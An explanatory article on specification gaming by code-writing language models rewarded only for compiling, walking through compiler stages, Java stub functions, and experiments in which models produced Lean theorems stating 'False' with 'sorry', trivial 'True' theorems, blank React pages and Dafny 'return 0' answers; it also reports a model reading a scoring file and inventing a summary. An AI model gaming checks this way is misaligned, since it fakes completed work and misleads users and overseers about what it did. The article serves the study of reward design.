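# Specification gaming by coding agents when the reward checks only that the code compiles

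## What a compiler checks and what it leaves unchecked

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a computer can run. It also checks that the code obeys the rules of the programming language, and stops with an error message if it does not. Builders of AI systems that write code often use this check as a measure of success because it costs little and takes no human time. But code can obey every rule of a language and do nothing useful, and in experiments that rewarded language models only for compilation, models have drifted towards writing such code.

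A coding agent is a language model that writes and edits code in a loop: it changes a file, runs a tool such as the compiler, reads the output and makes its next change. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, the typical agent has a terminal, a file editor and other tools. The harness is the software around the model. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, it calls the model, handles the model's requests to use tools and determines when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out tasks and grades the results. Here, "harness" means either one, since both can run a compiler and act on the result.

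The harness turns the outcome of its checks into a reward, a number that the training process tries to raise. No harness can compute whether the user got what she wanted, so builders pick something measurable to stand in for it, called a proxy objective. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) argue that every check on a coding agent is a proxy, partly because people often cannot state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it.

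### The stages of compilation

Suppose a small firm asks a coding agent for a function that totals its unpaid invoices. A function is a named piece of a program that takes some input and usually gives back a result. In Java, a common language with declared types, a correct version looks like this:

```java
static long totalUnpaid(List<Invoice> invoices) {
    long total = 0;
    for (Invoice inv : invoices) {
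        if (!inv.isPaid()) {
            total += inv.amount();
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

The first line declares that the function takes a list of invoices and returns a whole number, here an amount in cents. The total starts at zero, and the loop goes through the invoices one at a time. The exclamation mark means "not", so the loop adds the amount of each unpaid invoice to the total.

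Compilers differ in detail, but the order of work described in *Overview of the compiler*, a chapter of the Rust compiler's developer guide (rustc-dev-guide), is fairly typical.

1. **Parsing.** The compiler cuts the text into tokens (words, numbers, punctuation) and arranges them in a tree that shows which part belongs to which. A missing bracket or semicolon in the invoice function causes an error here.
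2. **Name resolution.** The compiler connects each name to the thing it refers to. If the last line read `return totl`, the compiler would find nothing of that name and stop.
3. **Type checking.** A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or an invoice. An attempt to return the text "none" where the first line promises a number fails at this stage. Related checks follow the paths that a run of the program could take, and catch a variable that the program reads before giving it a value, or a function that promises a number and can reach its end without returning one.
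4. **Code generation.** The compiler translates the program into machine instructions, and a further tool links them with the libraries they need. A missing library can still cause a failure. Mistakes in the logic of the invoice function cannot, because the translation works just as well on wrong logic.

What you can conclude from a successful compile depends on the language. Python's compilation step does little more than parse the code, so a misspelt name usually goes unnoticed until the line containing it runs. The language therefore also matters when interpreting a compile rate, which is the share of a model's outputs that the compiler or equivalent build step accepts.

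No step in this sequence involves the request. The Rust compiler's developers list correctness among their goals, meaning that the compiled program does what its source text specifies. If the source text specifies the wrong thing, a correct compiler reproduces the mistake.

### Three wrong versions that compile

Take the exclamation mark out of the invoice function and it adds up the paid invoices instead of the unpaid ones. Every name still resolves and every type still fits. Two shorter versions also compile:

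```java
static long totalUnpaid(List<Invoice> invoices) {
    return 0;
}
```

```java
static long totalUnpaid(List<Invoice> invoices) {
    throw new UnsupportedOperationException();
}
```

The first function returns zero whatever the invoices contain. The second only raises an error, which Java allows even though the function is declared to return a number. Java's rules forbid only a function that can reach its end normally without returning the value. Oracle's *Chapter 14. Blocks and Statements*, part of the official Java specification, classifies raising an error as "abrupt" completion, so the rule doesn't apply. An older copy of the specification, on a Microsoft site, gives the example of a method called `pitch` that is declared to return a whole number but only raises an error with the message "90 mph?!".

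Programmers use the term "stub" for such code, which has the required outer form but little or none of the required behaviour. Stubs have a legitimate use because they let a team compile the rest of a program while one part is still missing. The compiler would reject a completely empty body for `totalUnpaid` because that function must return a number. If the firm had asked for a function that sends reminders and returns nothing, a pair of empty braces would have compiled.

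Languages with richer type systems make code meet more requirements before it compiles. The Rust compiler, for instance, has a "borrow checker" that enforces rules about which parts of a program may use or change a piece of data at a given moment. A programmer can also put more of the task into the types. If the firm's software had a separate type for unpaid invoices, and `totalUnpaid` accepted only a list of those, the function would have no condition that anyone could reverse, but `return 0` would still compile.

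Proof languages such as Dafny and Lean can check more. The programmer can attach a statement to the function, for example that the result equals the sum of the amounts of all unpaid invoices, and the compiler rejects any body for which it has no proof of the statement. This statement rules out `return 0`. But if the attached statement requires only that the result is never negative, `return 0` satisfies it. The added protection covers only what somebody has written down. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on checks for agents, makes the same point about automated checks in general, which it says cannot establish correctness if the human never clearly specified what they wanted.

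Even a more advanced compiler would need the written statement and the proof. The Qwen Team cite Rice's theorem (1953), under which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as totalling unpaid invoices. Proof languages therefore require a proof, and they reject some correct programs because nobody has found one.

### The ladder of checks

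Compilation is one rung on a ladder of checks that a harness might apply.

| Check | What it costs | Invoice versions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | A parser and a fraction of a second | All four |
| Compiles | A compiler, the project's libraries, seconds to minutes | All four |
| Runs without crashing | A safe place to run the code, sample input, a time limit | Correct, reversed condition, `return 0` |
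| Passes visible tests | Someone to work out the right answers beforehand | Correct, and others if the tests are weak |
| Passes held-out checks | Further tests, outside both the agent's view and its reward | Correct, if the tests are well chosen |
| Does what the user wanted | The time of someone who knows the business | Perhaps none |

A weak test is easy to write by accident. Suppose the only visible test contains one paid and one unpaid invoice, each for 40 euros. The correct total is 40, but the version with the reversed condition also returns 40 because it counts the paid invoice instead. Similarly, `return 0` would pass a test with an empty list. A held-out check with 100 euros unpaid and 30 paid distinguishes all three versions. Even the correct version can give the wrong total in use if customers sometimes pay half an invoice, because nobody had mentioned partial payments and the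 code counts the whole amount as owed.

Some training schemes assign a different reward to each level of checking that a program passes. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a program +1 if it passes all its unit tests (small automatic tests of single functions), −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. With decent tests, the correct invoice function would get +1, the reversed condition and `return 0` would get −0.3 each, and the version that only raises an error would get −0.6. For tasks without unit tests, the scheme gives +1 to a program that compiles and −1 to one that does not, so all four versions would get +1.

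The compiler signal was one of several terms in that method. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023), the method also scores matches in the code's structure and data flow, and it includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting distribution. Other schemes group outcomes differently. *RLTF* (2023), which also trains on unit-test feedback, sorts them into error, failure and pass, and puts code that will not compile in the same group as code that runs out of time.

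Developers may reward code just for compiling partly because tests take time to run. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which is about training agents on long tasks, describes test execution as an important efficiency bottleneck. But many tests are fast. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* groups tests with type checkers as deterministic checks that take milliseconds to seconds, and describes review by an AI model as slower, more expensive and less consistent.

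Getting the tests is the larger difficulty. The Qwen Team take a change that programmers have merged into a public project, split it into the fix and its tests, restore the project to its earlier state and build an isolated environment for it. They then require the tests to fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Even so, their examples of bad tasks include tests of functions unrelated to the instruction and tests whose expected output contains a typo. A compiler needs no such preparation. It comes with the language, works on any task in that language, and always gives the same result for the same code and settings.

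The Qwen Team rate checks on scalability (whether they can run cheaply at the volume training needs), faithfulness (how much of the user's intent they reflect) and robustness (whether they hold up as the model gets better at exploiting them). They do not rate compilation by itself, but on their scheme it would do about as well as any check on scalability and very badly on faithfulness. Expert review does very well on faithfulness and badly on scalability.

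### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of its examples is a student who gets homework answers right by copying them. If the specification is "the code compiles", `return 0` fits the definition. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so read literally it also covers the reversed condition, which a programmer would call an ordinary bug. A harness that only compiles the code cannot distinguish a mistake from deliberate gaming.

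Reward hacking is specification gaming directed at a reward. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, point out that some writers use the term only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploited score. The Qwen Team reserve it for false positives (wrong solutions that pass) in which the agent actively exploits something, such as a leaked copy of the answer. By that definition, it is unclear whether a model that has merely picked up the habit of writing `return 0` is reward hacking. The broader usage is more convenient here because the harness records the same score either way.

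*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it through behaviour that the scoring rules allow. In the second, the environment has too few restrictions, and the agent finds a way around the task. Writing `return 0` under a compile-only reward belongs to the first category. Editing the build settings so that the compiler skips a broken file is closer to the second. Tighter restrictions would prevent the edit but not the `return 0`.

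### A reward changes the model, an acceptance rule selects

The same compiler check can be used to train a model or to select among its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, the harness computes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make programs with high rewards more probable. *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods of this kind. A deployed harness usually trains nothing and uses the check only to decide which outputs to accept, with a rule such as "submit the change once the build passes". AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, similarly used unit tests to filter its samples and, as *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* notes, did not learn from the results.

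An invented example shows how using compilation as a filter differs from using it as a reward. Suppose that in 100 attempts at the invoice function, a model writes 50 correct versions, 10 with the reversed condition, 5 that return zero and 35 that do not compile. Keeping only the 65 that compile raises the share of correct versions from 50% to 77%, and there are still ten correct versions for every `return 0`. The filter does not change the model, so the next 100 attempts come from the same one. If compilation is a reward instead, training changes the model, and the mix of attempts can shift. An agent that retries after a failed build falls between these cases, because its weights stay fixed but the error message is added to the text from which it produces the next attempt.

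Gaming can occur under an acceptance rule too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a set of small data-entry tasks, one of which had an empty description. They stated in the prompt that a loose check would look only for an answer to every task in the correct basic format. Such a check closely resembles compilation. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was meant to summarise was missing, read the scoring file, and made up a summary in the required format.

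The two mechanisms are also connected, because training affects how a model behaves once deployed. The same researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models, where the second model in each pair had received further reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the second model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Greater ability may explain part of the increase, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to game them.

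## Experiments in which compilation was the only reward

Three research teams have trained language models on a reward that depended on compilation and little else. Two worked on translating mathematics into a proof language, and the third on small web apps. Two teams ran the compile-only version to learn which of a longer list of checks they could drop, and one ran it to get gamed outputs to study. In all three experiments, the compile rate rose steeply while most outputs became unrelated to the task. A fourth experiment, in which compilation earned a tenth of the full reward, suggests the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker.

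The models in these experiments were simpler than coding agents. Each wrote its answer in one go and never ran the compiler itself, so changes in its output came from training, not from reading error messages.

### Lean statements and "sorry"

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate mathematical problems from English into Lean, a task called autoformalization. This is the first step towards having a computer check a proof. Few human-made translations exist to learn from, which makes reinforcement learning attractive. The team took its training problems from miniF2F (488 problems from school exercises and contests) and ProofNet (371 university-level problems).

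The model had to translate only the statement of each problem. Proving it is a separate job for later. But a theorem in Lean has a slot for the proof, and something must go there before the file compiles. Lean provides the keyword `sorry` for this purpose. A simple translated statement might look like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := sorry
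```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers and assumes that both are even. The second line states that their sum is even. After `:=`, `sorry` stands in for the proof. Lean still checks the names and types in the statement.

`sorry` is thus a stub for a proof, like the Java function that only raises an error. Huang and colleagues told the model to use it, so its presence in an answer isn't a sign of gaming. But Lean normally rejects a false theorem because nobody can supply a proof of it, and `sorry` removes that safeguard, so a false statement compiles as easily as a true one.

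The full reward in this experiment was 1 if the Lean translation of an English problem passed two checks, and 0 otherwise. The Lean compiler first checked the translation. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) then checked whether it had the same conditions and conclusion as the English problem.

The team trained with a simplified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This method samples a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, for the same prompt, scores each against the others, and makes the better ones more probable. The team used four rollouts per group.

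### Removing one check at a time

Huang and colleagues then repeated the training with one of the two checks removed. They tested the resulting models on ProofNet, whose problems were also used in training.

| Reward during training | Compiles | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.73% | not reported | 4.04% |
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
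| Compiler and judge | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

With the compiler as the only check, every translation compiled and the judge accepted none. According to Huang and colleagues, the model quickly learned to give the same simple statement whatever the problem was. They print one such answer. The problem asks for a proof that a holomorphic function (a differentiable function of complex numbers) is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model answered:

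```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

In Lean, `False` is a statement that has no proof. The theorem therefore claims a contradiction, and it compiles because `sorry` stands in for the proof. It omits the problem's function, the function's domain and the condition on it. Only the theorem's name still relates to the problem, and it mentions the real part instead of the imaginary part.

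Training with the compile-only reward also made the model worse at translation. The share of its translations that both compiled and satisfied the judge fell from about 4% before training to zero afterwards.

In the opposite experiment, where the judge's approval was the only reward, the model began copying English sentences from the problem into its answers. The judge accepted about three quarters of these answers as consistent with the original, and in a sense they were, but only one in 371 compiled. The judge's instructions had told it to reject anything in a "weird format", so this result is also relevant to how far one can trust such judges.

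Compilation was fairly good evidence of a faithful translation before training rewarded it. The untrained model's percentages correspond to 25 compiling translations out of 371, and the judge accepted 15 of those 25. The judge also accepted every compiling translation from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that the team tested without further training. After compile-only training, the judge accepted 0 of 371 translations, although a developer could reasonably have concluded from the earlier numbers that a higher compile rate would bring more faithful translations.

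The compiler also rejects translations that are nearly right. GPT-4o produced translations that compiled for only about 4% of the ProofNet problems. Huang and colleagues show one that failed because it used `is_open` where the current Lean library has `IsOpen`, although it kept the meaning of the problem. A compile-only reward would give that translation 0 and the contradiction 1.

Even without gaming, models with similar compile rates can differ greatly in how often their translations pass both checks. The team trained another copy of the model on about 25,000 pairs of English and Lean statements by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Its translations compiled for 35.85% of the ProofNet problems, almost the same rate as the model trained with both checks. But only 18.87% of its translations passed both checks, compared with 26.15% for the model trained with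 both.

It is unclear which base model the one-check runs used. Huang and colleagues label it Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but their figure for training with both checks is identical to one they give elsewhere for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a version specialised in code. The untrained figures in the table are for the Coder version. The general version starts even lower, at 2.43% compiling and 1.62% passing both checks, so the conclusion is the same for either.

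The team doesn't state how many times it repeated the runs. It also trained the model without a KL penalty, which might have slowed the collapse into a single statement by keeping the model near its starting distribution. The experiment doesn't show how large that effect would have been.

Huang and colleagues came closer to gradually weakening the second check by replacing the judge used in training, DeepSeek-V3, with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested the trained models on 1,000 problems from university textbooks. With sixteen attempts at each problem, the model trained with the weaker judge produced compiling translations for more problems (79.8% against 66.7%), but translations that passed both checks for slightly fewer (31.3% against 33.6%). With a single attempt, both rates were higher under the weaker judge. The weaker judge was also used for the final grading, so the grading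 may have favoured the model trained with it.

### A measured gap on a 12-billion-parameter model

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used the same task in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* to study whether one model can detect gaming by reading the reasoning that another model writes before its answer. To encourage gaming, they rewarded the model for writing a Lean statement that compiled and for laying out its answer in the required format. An LLM judge also compared each statement with the original problem, but its verdict did not affect the reward in the runs relevant here, so it served as a held-out check.

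Anwar and colleagues' example of gamed output is a theorem that states `True`, with the one-word proof `trivial`. Unlike the contradiction in the earlier experiment, this theorem is correct and has a real proof, so banning `sorry` would not exclude it. Like the contradiction, it is useless because it has nothing to do with the problem.

The experiment was run first on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder model and then on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4-12B-IT, which reportedly reproduced the general pattern of the Qwen results. The Gemma figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds, and they compare the first 20 batches of training with the last 20. The share that did not compile is 100% minus the share that did.

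| Outcome | Start of compile-only training | End of compile-only training | After training on compiler and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, judged faithful | 16.5% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| Compiles, judged unfaithful | 5.6% | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| Does not compile | 77.9% | 6.4% | 73.1% |

During training, the compile rate rose from about 22% to about 94%, while the share of faithful translations fell by more than a third.

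These figures show the difference between using the compiler as a filter and using it as a reward. If you had kept only the outputs that compiled, about 75% of them would have been faithful at the start of training, but only 11% at the end, after rewarding the model for compiling.

Most of the unfaithful statements replaced attempts that would previously have failed to compile. The share of faithful translations fell by a comparatively small amount, about six percentage points. The difference between the two kinds of training was larger. Rewarding the judge's approval as well as compilation raised the faithful share to 23.2%, compared with 10.4% when only compilation was rewarded. This comparison is a little rough because the 23.2% comes from a final evaluation and the 10.4% from the last batches of training.

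Anwar and colleagues call the middle row of the table the "hacking rate", but it counts every statement that compiles and is rejected by the judge. Some of these are ordinary mistakes. Before training, the Qwen model often dropped a condition or replaced a general symbol with a particular number, and such errors probably explain much of the 5.6% at Gemma's start. The final 83.2% may also include both empty theorems and poor translations, which the measure doesn't separate. Any errors by the judge also affect the rate.

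In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, no faithful translations survived, while here about one in ten did. Several differences between the setups could explain this, including the model, the requirement to write out reasoning first, and the number of rollouts grouped for each problem (sixteen instead of four). Neither team varied these one at a time.

Gemma was the largest model that any of the three teams trained on compilation alone, and it is small by the standards of 2026. It also performed poorly on the honest version of the task. Even when the reward included faithfulness, only about a quarter of its statements compiled, which Anwar and colleagues describe as a limit of the model's ability. A model that already wrote valid Lean nearly every time would gain less from writing empty statements under the same reward. One therefore cannot assume that the 83% applies to commercial coding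 agents, which usually work in languages they write well.

### Web apps that compile and show a blank page

The third experiment involved ordinary programming. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, trained small models to write web apps from short requests. The apps used React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. React programs usually contain JSX, a notation for writing page elements, such as headings and buttons, within the code. Browsers cannot run JSX directly, so a tool called Babel first translates it into plain JavaScript.

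The team counted an app as compiling if Babel could translate it and the Chromium browser could then display it without errors. This test does more than most compilers because it also loads the page, but a blank page that loads without errors still passes.

The full reward combined four signals:

- the result of this build step, with a large penalty for failure
- the findings of ESLint, a "linter" that searches code for likely mistakes without running it
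- an LLM judge's score for the source code
- a second score from a model that looked at a screenshot of the page

The two judges require a model call for every rollout, while the build step and the linter use almost no compute, so the team tested whether these last two would be enough on their own. Both only subtract points. ESLint, for instance, takes off 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning. An app in which neither tool finds a problem therefore gets the best possible score, however little it does.

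Trained on these two signals, Qwen2.5-3B reached a compile rate of about 74% on held-out requests. The apps degenerated into a short skeleton, with a header and a few labelled input fields, followed by placeholder or repeated text. Yang and colleagues report that the browser showed a blank page. They also write that the visual quality of the apps "stagnates", but give no number for it, so the size of the loss in quality is unknown. For their other comparisons, they had a model choose the better of two screenshots and published the resulting numbers.

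Yang and colleagues report that adding the code judge removed the problem and that the screenshot judge brought a further, optional improvement. With the full reward, the same model's code compiled more than 90% of the time, a higher rate than when it was trained without the judges. One possible reason is that the code judge is instructed to check for valid syntax as well as assess the task, which gives the model a second incentive to write code that runs. But the team used one random seed for each setup unless it noted otherwise, so part of the difference could be chance.

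An appendix to the paper prints one full rollout, which appears to answer a request for a crop rotation planner. The code opens a container, shows the heading "Crop Rotation Planner" and adds two number fields, one for plots and one for crops, but nothing in it stores a crop or plans a rotation. Both fields lack the quotation mark that should end the styling text. A button follows, but its definition turns into stray words such as "type you you appropriate all" and is never properly closed.

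Yang and colleagues write that the code satisfied the static checks, and they give the compile success for its batch as 1.0, but it is hard to see how this text could compile. JSX lets a quoted value run over several lines, so after the first missing quotation mark a parser would read on to the next quotation mark and then reach words and punctuation where the language does not allow them. ESLint should also have reported an error, since it has to parse a file before checking it and treats a parsing failure as fatal.

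The harness may have altered the text before passing it to the two tools. React apps normally define and export a component function, but the printed code has no such function and exports nothing, so some step may have wrapped or repaired it. The build step may also have reported success whenever the browser produced a screenshot, and a page whose code has failed can still produce a blank one. Or the printed version may differ from what the model wrote. The value of 1.0 describes the whole batch, but if it is an average, every rollout must have passed, including this one.

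If the build check was weaker than a real compiler, the 74% overstates how much of the code was valid, and some of the degeneration came from a fault in the harness. A stricter parser would have rejected the unclosed quotation marks and the unfinished button, but it would still have accepted a page with a heading and two fields that do nothing. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that rewarding a model for passing a build check and a linter can leave it writing useless apps, but poor evidence of what a correctly working compiler would have accepted.

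### Partial credit for a program that builds

Many training schemes use compilation as one step toward a higher reward. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) shows how even a small reward for that step can matter. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in the proof language Dafny. Each task gave the model a description, the formal conditions the program had to meet, and an empty body to fill in.

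The harness first built the program with Dafny's proof checking switched off, so this stage was an ordinary compilation. If the build succeeded, it ran the proof checker. The reward was 1 for a program that Dafny could prove met its conditions, 0.1 for one that built but failed the proof, and 0 for anything else. The harness also compared the conditions with the originals and gave 0 to a program that changed them or disabled the proof. Like Huang and colleagues, Tan used no KL penalty.

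The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The 0.1 credit for building can have contributed only a little to that peak, because even if every program that failed the proof had built and received the credit, at least 53% of programs would have had to pass the proof for the average to reach 0.581.

Many of the proofs, however, had little value. Tan read the model's answers to five validation problems, logged throughout training, and found that they had become short and repetitive. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, required only a non-negative result, and the model returned 0, as in the invoice example. In other tasks, the conditions included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model just called it.

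Tan also describes a weaker tendency for the model to settle on standard pieces of Dafny that compiled but failed verification. He links this to the 0.1 reward that such programs earned. Tan gives no rate for the behaviour, and the handful of logged problems is too small to show how common it was. He also did not train a version without the partial credit, so it is unclear whether the templates would disappear if compiling alone earned nothing.

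A later run in the thesis may contain a stronger hint. Tan removed tasks whose conditions were too weak or gave away the solution, then trained again on the rest. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097, while the reward on the training tasks fell to 0.090. If the scoring was the same as before, a model whose programs all built but never passed the proof would score 0.1.

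Tan interprets the low scores as a sign that the filtered tasks were stricter. That can explain why the scores stayed below those of the first run, but not why they fell during the second, since the tasks did not change. The fall would be explained if the model resorted to writing programs that merely build. It would also be explained if the model solved about a tenth of the tasks and failed to build anything for the rest. Only a separate count of the programs that built could distinguish the two explanations.

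## Why training drifts towards empty code

A compile-only reward gives the same score to a working invoice function and to `return 0`. Useless outputs still took over in the experiments above because they get that score more reliably. A stub compiles almost every time, while a real attempt at the task often fails to compile, and training reinforces whichever outputs compiled in the latest batch. How far the drift goes depends on what the model wrote before training and on the details of the training method.

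### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

GRPO, the method that Huang and colleagues used for their Lean translations, turns each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of its group:

```
A = (r − mean) / standard deviation
```

Here r is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over all rollouts for the same prompt. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

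Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the invoice function. Six are honest attempts at the task, and two of those compile. The other two are stubs, and both compile. The group has four rewards of 1 and four of 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every attempt that compiles gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and every failure gets −1.

| Kind of attempt | Compile (+1 each) | Fail (−1 each) | Average advantage |
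|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 4 | −1/3 |
| Stub | 2 | 0 | +1 |

An honest attempt that compiles gets the same credit as a stub. The averages still matter, because a change to the model's weights affects many outputs at once. All six honest attempts might open with a loop over the invoices. Two of them compile and four fail, so on balance the update makes that opening less likely. The update also favours whatever distinguishes the two successes, such as a correctly spelt method name. The same batch therefore makes the model better at writing real code and less likely to write it.

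Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. If seven honest attempts fail to compile and the eighth is a stub that compiles, the stub's advantage is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4.

When all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens whether all eight fail to compile or all eight are stubs that compile. A real attempt at the task that compiled would get the same reward as the stubs, so its advantage would also be zero. Once a model writes only stubs for a task, a compile-only reward therefore does not push it back towards real attempts.

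### What a KL penalty would preserve

None of this means that the model has to end up writing stubs. The clearest way to see why is to work out the best possible result under a KL penalty. Training then tries to maximise

```
average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)
```

where π₀ is the starting model and π the model in training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved, as the average of log(π/π₀) over the outputs of π. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

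Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that one distribution maximises this quantity:

```
π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β)
```

Here x is the prompt, y an output and r(y) its reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in the formula add up to 1, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. The title of the 2022 paper refers to the formula's similarity to Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

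With a compile-only reward, r(y) is 1 if the output compiles and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies the probability of every compiling output by the same factor, exp(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1, so the relative odds of any two compiling outputs stay the same. As β approaches 0, the factor grows without limit and the result approaches the starting distribution restricted to outputs that compile. A harness that resamples until an output compiles draws from this restricted distribution.

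Suppose 2% of a model's outputs for a task are stubs, which always compile, and the other 98% are real attempts, 40% of which compile.

| Output | Starting model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, compiles | 39.2% | 62.4% | 95.1% |
| Stub | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Does not compile | 58.8% | 34.4% | 0% |

The last column shows shares of the 41.2% of outputs that compiled at the start, so stubs make up 2/41.2, or 4.9%, of those outputs. The compile rate can rise from 41% to 100% while stubs remain rare.

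If β is exactly 0, there is no penalty, and more than one policy is optimal. A model that writes only stubs gets an average reward of 1, as does a model that writes only correct programs. Korbak and colleagues state that maximising reward alone "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse", but their argument mainly concerns a reward with one highest-scoring output. If several outputs tie, they claim only that the model ends up putting all its probability on those outputs. Under a compile-only reward, an enormous number of programs tie, so collapse is possible but not required, and the outcome depends on the path training takes.

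A weak KL penalty does little to change that route. In the example, the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.9 for the ideal mixture in the last column and about 3.9 for a model that writes only stubs. With β at 0.1, the stub-only model therefore loses about 0.3 more points of reward than the ideal mixture, which is substantial when compiling earns 1. With β at 0.001, the difference is about 0.003 points, which random variation between batches could easily hide.

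Values that small are common. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write code for graphics processors, at first with no KL penalty. When long training runs began to produce repetitive nonsense, they tried penalties of 0.001 and 0.01, which slowed learning and did not fix the problem. They were not testing whether the penalty prevents gaming, so their result is only weak evidence of how it would affect stubs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that in training on human feedback, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point.

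### One-line Python functions

In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary reward maximisation with a method that aims directly at the original model's distribution restricted to code that compiles. They started with a small GPT-2 model they had trained on Python functions from GitHub. About 56% of the functions it wrote compiled, which in Python means little more than correct syntax.

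They first trained it with Reinforce, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, and a reward of 1 for every function that compiled. The compile rate rose quickly, but the functions became much shorter and simpler. Most had a single line in the body, like this one:

```python
def summary(self):
    return self._series
```

The alternative, KL-DPG, gives each compiling sample a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the model that currently produces the samples. If training has doubled the probability of a one-line function, its weight halves, which counteracts further growth. KL-DPG also raised the compile rate, while shortening and simplifying the functions only slightly. However, several of its samples printed in the paper still fail to compile.

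In a third version, the team used Reinforce again but tried to keep the model close to the original by setting the reward for a compiling function to that function's probability under the original model. The trained model ended up writing one function over and over, a two-line method called `set_OwnerId`. This happened because the expected reward is highest when the model writes only the most probable function that compiles. A KL penalty would have discouraged this because it also lowers the reward when the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs.

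The model in this experiment had no task and could write any functions. A one-line function that returns a stored value can be good code. The experiment is therefore evidence of a drift towards short programs, but only indirect evidence of a drift towards programs that ignore a request.

In Anwar and colleagues' work on Lean translation, the model did have a task. In theory, a very small KL penalty favours the starting model's distribution restricted to outputs that compile, which would have kept the faithful share of compiling statements roughly where it started. That share instead fell sharply during compile-only training, so training evidently ended far from the restricted distribution.

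### Two ways to raise the compile rate

A model can raise its compile rate by getting better at real code or by writing more stubs. If s is the share of stubs and c the share of honest attempts that compile, the compile rate is

```
s + (1 − s) · c
```

A toy model shows how the two kinds of change compare. Suppose that training can adjust only s and c, each through its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), and always moves in the direction that raises the compile rate fastest. The log-odds of s then grow at a rate of s(1 − s)(1 − c), and those of c at a rate of c(1 − s)(1 − c). The ratio of the two rates is s to c, so the log-odds of whichever is larger at the start grow faster.

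If a model starts with 2% stubs and 40% of its honest attempts compile, its skill initially improves twenty times as fast as its stub share grows. By the time 99% of honest attempts compile, stubs have risen only to about 2.3% of outputs. If the task is much harder, so that only 1% of honest attempts compile at the start, stubs grow to 99% of outputs while the compile rate for honest attempts rises only to about 2.3%.

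The toy model treats both changes as equally easy to learn, but the change towards empty code is probably easier. `return 0` compiles for every function that returns a number, so reinforcing it on one such task helps on all the others. Learning the correct name of a library function helps only on tasks that use that function.

**Task difficulty** matters even without these dynamics. In the harder version of the example, just under 1% of the starting outputs are honest programs that compile, and 2% are stubs. Restricting the model to outputs that compile raises the share of stubs to 67%. So on a task the model can hardly do, even the ideal result under a small KL penalty is mostly stubs.

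**The starting share of stubs** affects whether any appear in training, since a reward can only reinforce outputs that the model has sampled. If one output in 200 is a stub, a group of 16 rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 27% chance. The starting share depends on earlier training, and a prompt that allows placeholders can raise it.

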